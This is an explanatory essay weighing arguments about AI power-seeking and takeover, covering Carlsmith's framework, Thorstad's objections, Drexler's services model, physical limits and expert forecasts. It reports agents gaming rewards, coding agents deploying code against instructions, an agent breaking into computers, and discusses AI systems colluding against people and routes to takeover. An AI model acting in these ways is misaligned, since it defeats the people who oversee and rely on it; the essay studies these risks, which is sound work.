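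In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith replied that not splitting the argument into separate premises can hide how many things have to be true. He also added an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises. His reply is fair, but reviewers still reached very different overall estimates of the risk. One put it above 77 percent, partly because he expected institutions to respond so badly that people could fail even if the technical problem were not especially hard.

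### When seeking power would be rational

A system that could take power would still need a reason to do so. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith writes that he was too vague about this in some earlier work. Seeking power would be rational only if the system chose its actions by comparing plans, followed the plan it chose, and considered taking power as an option. It would also have to care about something far enough in the future for the power to be useful. A coding agent with ten minutes to finish a task might not have time to break into extra computers, even if they would help.

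Seeking power also has to be better than the best alternative. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, an earlier post by Carlsmith, names five factors that affect this. In a simple form, a system would seek power if

*p*(*A* − *I*) − (1 − *p*)*F* > *S*

Here *p* is its chance of success and *A* (ambition) is how much it values the power. *I* (inhibition) is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to gain that power. *F* is how bad it considers a failed attempt, and *S* is how satisfied it would be with the best ordinary option.

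Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal about $10 million, but would then have to live abroad under a false identity. She thinks she has a 50 percent chance of getting away with it. Suppose that, on an arbitrary scale, *A* is 100, *I* is 30, *F* is 80 and *S* is 20. Stealing is worth 0.5 × 70 − 0.5 × 80 = −5, which is less than *S*, so she keeps her job. If she were 99 percent sure of success, stealing would be worth 68.5, and she would do it. But if she also disliked lying and stealing enough to raise *I* to 90, stealing would be worth only 9.1, and she would keep her job.

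Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments by writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky assume that an AI system could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. If so, *p* is close to 1, and the system can probably find a method that none of its inhibitions rule out. Even slight ambition is then enough to motivate a takeover. In one of Bostrom's examples, a system told to make at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. That plan makes sense only if taking over has almost no downside for the system.

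If a takeover would be difficult, all five factors matter, and developers could try to change any of them. Carlsmith finds it "much less clear" that superintelligent agents would have incentives to seek power by default than that they could plan for it. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face suggests that an agent's inhibitions against breaking into a computer can be weak. It is much weaker evidence about a takeover, because a takeover would be far more likely to fail and would require far worse actions.

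Other AI systems might also keep a powerful one in check. Carlsmith thinks people could prevent any single system from being able to take over alone, but only with a lot of help from other powerful systems. That protection would fail if those systems co-operated against people, or if each stopped following instructions.

### From useful power to total power

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the usual arguments for AI power-seeking may show that power would help agents with many different goals, but not that those agents would pursue it, let alone until they had permanently disempowered humanity. Thorstad could use more money for many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law.

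An AI system with flawed goals might also be harmless. One that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, since it had a goal people didn't want, but it would not be a reason to fear for humanity. The argument for catastrophe depends on systems having goals so flawed that they would accept human disempowerment to achieve them.

Thorstad accepts that training can produce the wrong goals. One agent, rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. But he expects language models to understand what people want much better than these simple systems did. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would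 give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons.

This refusal shows that the model could recognise a terrible plan in conversation, but it does not guarantee that an agent would avoid one while working. For example, coding agents have tried to deploy code against explicit instructions, though that is far less extreme than sacrificing humanity to a goal. Such incidents support the claim that agents can override instructions, but not the much stronger claim that Thorstad disputes.

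Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that most goals would lead an agent to seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues, for example, analysed a model where most reward functions favour keeping options open. Thorstad concludes that such theorems also fail to establish catastrophic power-seeking. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* gives a related reason for caution, which it credits to Ben Garfinkel: most arrangements of car parts don't form a working car, but carmakers don't choose an arrangement at random. AI developers don't choose goals at random either, though it is an open question whether they can choose well enough.

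In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales examines what would follow if AI systems gained great power. They might control people illegitimately, deprive them of the means to live good lives, or take away humanity's influence over the course of civilisation. These outcomes can occur separately; for example, AI systems might make all the major decisions while most people still had food, homes and friends. Bales finds that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI systems, and he considers the case for expecting such systems speculative.

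### The case against building fully autonomous agents

Mitchell and colleagues oppose fully autonomous agents, and their argument does not depend on an AI takeover. They reviewed research, news and descriptions of AI products, identified 14 values that agents could affect, and considered how each would change as users gave up control.

| Effect of more autonomy | Values |
|---|---|
| More risk | Flexibility, privacy, safety, security |
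| More risk from weaknesses already in the model | Accuracy, consistency, humanlikeness, trust, truthfulness |
| More benefit and more risk | Assistiveness, efficiency, equity, relevance, sustainability |

They worry most about safety, since actions that are harmless separately can be dangerous in combination. Security also changes at their highest level. At the lower levels, developers control the code available to the agent and can, for instance, block messages to outsiders, but an agent that writes its own code might open a route they did not foresee.

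One risk can also increase another. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people are more likely to trust a system inappropriately if it is right most of the time. If the greenhouse software is usually right, the grower may stop checking it and give it access to a bank account to buy supplies. A mistake by the software, or a stranger who hijacks it, could then empty the account.

They compare this with a false alarm in 1980, when computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were flying towards North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people cross-checked the warning systems and found the error. The case shows the value of an independent check, though the faulty system was a detector and did not choose its own actions.

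Mitchell and colleagues find "no clear benefit" from full autonomy and recommend agents that leave people some control. Supporters of full autonomy argue that it could help scientists understand human intelligence, and that highly general AI could help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that even such an AI should remain under some human control.

Their review identifies plausible harms but does not measure how often they occur, so it cannot show that the harms outweigh the benefits for every use. Their claim that there is no clear benefit is also hard to apply to their whole top level, which would include the useful, closely watched agents that translated Bun. The case against agents that can escape the limits people set is much stronger, because such agents offer little that well-supervised ones could not, and people might be unable to correct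 their mistakes.

### Services instead of agents

Eric Drexler, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), questions whether very advanced AI needs to be a general agent. He describes a collection of services, each good at particular tasks. The grower could use one service to forecast the weather, another to design a pump and a third to compare suppliers, without giving any of them responsibility for the greenhouse. Services that help to develop AI could also improve the other services, so rapid progress would not require a single agent that rewrites itself.

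AI services might still behave like an agent when they work together. Drexler objects to the assumption that researchers have to treat a group of AI systems as one agent. A customer could have one service propose a plan and another criticise it, and benefit from their disagreement. But a company can pursue a goal even when its departments compete for money. Whether a group of services pursues a goal depends on how people connect them, much as a short program can turn a question-answering system into one that drives a car.

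Another reply is that competition will favour agents, because an agent can use every tool that a person can. As AI improves, a person who has to approve each step could become the slowest part of the process, and a company that removed that person could work faster than its rivals.

This pressure is real where mistakes do little harm, and human review already slows work at Anthropic. But companies compete on more than speed. ExxonMobil, for example, supervises its data-repair system even though the system could do the whole job alone. Competition therefore makes agents likely in many kinds of work, but it doesn't make a fully independent agent the best choice in all of them.

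Carlsmith takes a position between the two. He expects companies to keep building agents that can plan, because a good artificial employee needs to plan. But he also thinks people could get a great deal of useful work from systems that lack one or more of the dangerous properties.

### Physical and logistical limits

Critics of takeover scenarios accept that an AI system might be very intelligent but doubt that intelligence would be enough for a takeover. In some scenarios, a system designs new weapons and builds them within months. The critics point out that the F-35 fighter took about fifteen years from initial design to large-scale production, and that a chip factory costs billions of dollars and takes years to build. New weapons also need materials, specialised equipment and repeated tests, which reasoning cannot fully replace.

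Research may not speed up in proportion to the number of researchers. The number of academic papers published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, without an obvious matching increase in scientific progress. AlphaZero could learn Go quickly by playing against itself because it could determine the winner of each game from the rules, whereas a scientist, human or artificial, has to wait for the results of an experiment.

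In reply, defenders of the scenarios argue that AI systems could exchange ideas much faster than people, and that more effort tends to improve technologies. Laboratory robots like Ginkgo's can also run many small experiments at once, though something as large as an aircraft carrier could not be developed this way. The physical limits are a good reason to doubt a takeover within weeks, but a weaker reason to doubt one over decades. They also matter less if a system takes control of existing factories and weapons instead of building its own.

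The critics also doubt that an AI system could recruit people, because historical leaders relied heavily on personal presence and loyalty, and because a government could freeze the system's money. But an electrician needs only a plausible job and a payment. The objection is strongest against plans that depend on many knowing accomplices, since large-scale recruitment would be harder to hide, especially if it involved people with access to weapons.

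### Catastrophe without an independent system

A person could also supply the planning and awareness that an AI system lacks. For example, a government agency might use a highly capable system to break into foreign networks and manipulate public opinion, while its staff decide when to act and when to hide. The system would not need to want power or start anything itself. Stuxnet, a computer program with no goals of its own, physically damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges as part of a strategy that people devised.

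This danger could arrive earlier than Carlsmith's, because it requires only one of his three properties. It would also need different protections, such as controls on who can use a system. Investigators might find evidence in the messages and payments between the people involved. But a group of people can direct only so many systems at once, a limit independent agents would not have. People can also cause harm with capable systems through carelessness, as when Anthropic's misconfigured tests led its models to attack real organisations.

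None of this refutes Carlsmith, who explicitly examined only one kind of risk, but a low probability of power-seeking AI does not imply a low probability of catastrophe from AI. Bales adds that catastrophe could occur without malicious people or AI turning against humans, if people relied on AI in so many places that they no longer understood the world well enough to influence it.

### What the forecasts measure

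Forecasts about independence often use different milestones. The Decoder reported that in May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated the chance that an AI system would build its own successor with no human involvement. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, when they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports their answers and defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

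| Forecaster | Date | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, one person | April 2021, revised May 2022 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | About 5%, then more than 10% |
| Clark, one person | May 2026 | An AI successor built with no human involvement | About 30% by 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, a panel | April and May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists before 2100 | 80% (median) |
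| The same survey | April and May 2026 | Year of AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters (medians) |

The years 2050 and 2047 are conditional on AGI arriving this century. Given the 80 percent chance that it does, the experts' median year implies roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), though a panel's medians may not combine exactly this way.

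Clark's forecast and the panel's are about twenty years apart, partly because they concern different milestones. An AI system that could build a better model might still be a poor lawyer, so it could pass Clark's test but not the panel's. The reverse is also possible, since a system might outperform almost every professional but start work only when someone asked. Neither test requires a system to choose its own goals, make computer chips or do physical repairs such as replacing a greenhouse pump.

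Some of the gap probably reflects a real disagreement about the speed of progress. Clark can see unpublished work at a leading laboratory, but he has a stake in the company's success. Three months after his estimate, Anthropic found no AI research in its own records that it classed as fully independent, so reaching his milestone by 2027 would require a rapid change. But the panel may be too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute itself has written that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

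Even leading experts disagree about the danger. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for their work on AI. Bengio and Hinton take the threat to humanity seriously, while Bales quotes LeCun calling it "preposterously ridiculous". A survey can measure how common each view is among its respondents, and a detailed argument like Carlsmith's can identify which premise they disagree about, but neither establishes who is right.

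A single outcome also would not prove which estimate is right. Reaching 2070 without a catastrophe would be about four times as likely under Carlsmith's original 5 percent estimate as under his reviewer's 77 percent (0.95/0.23). That would favor the lower estimate, but the evidence would come too late to help anyone decide what to build. Clark's forecast will be easier to check because it runs only to the end of 2028 and companies can record which parts of the work people did.
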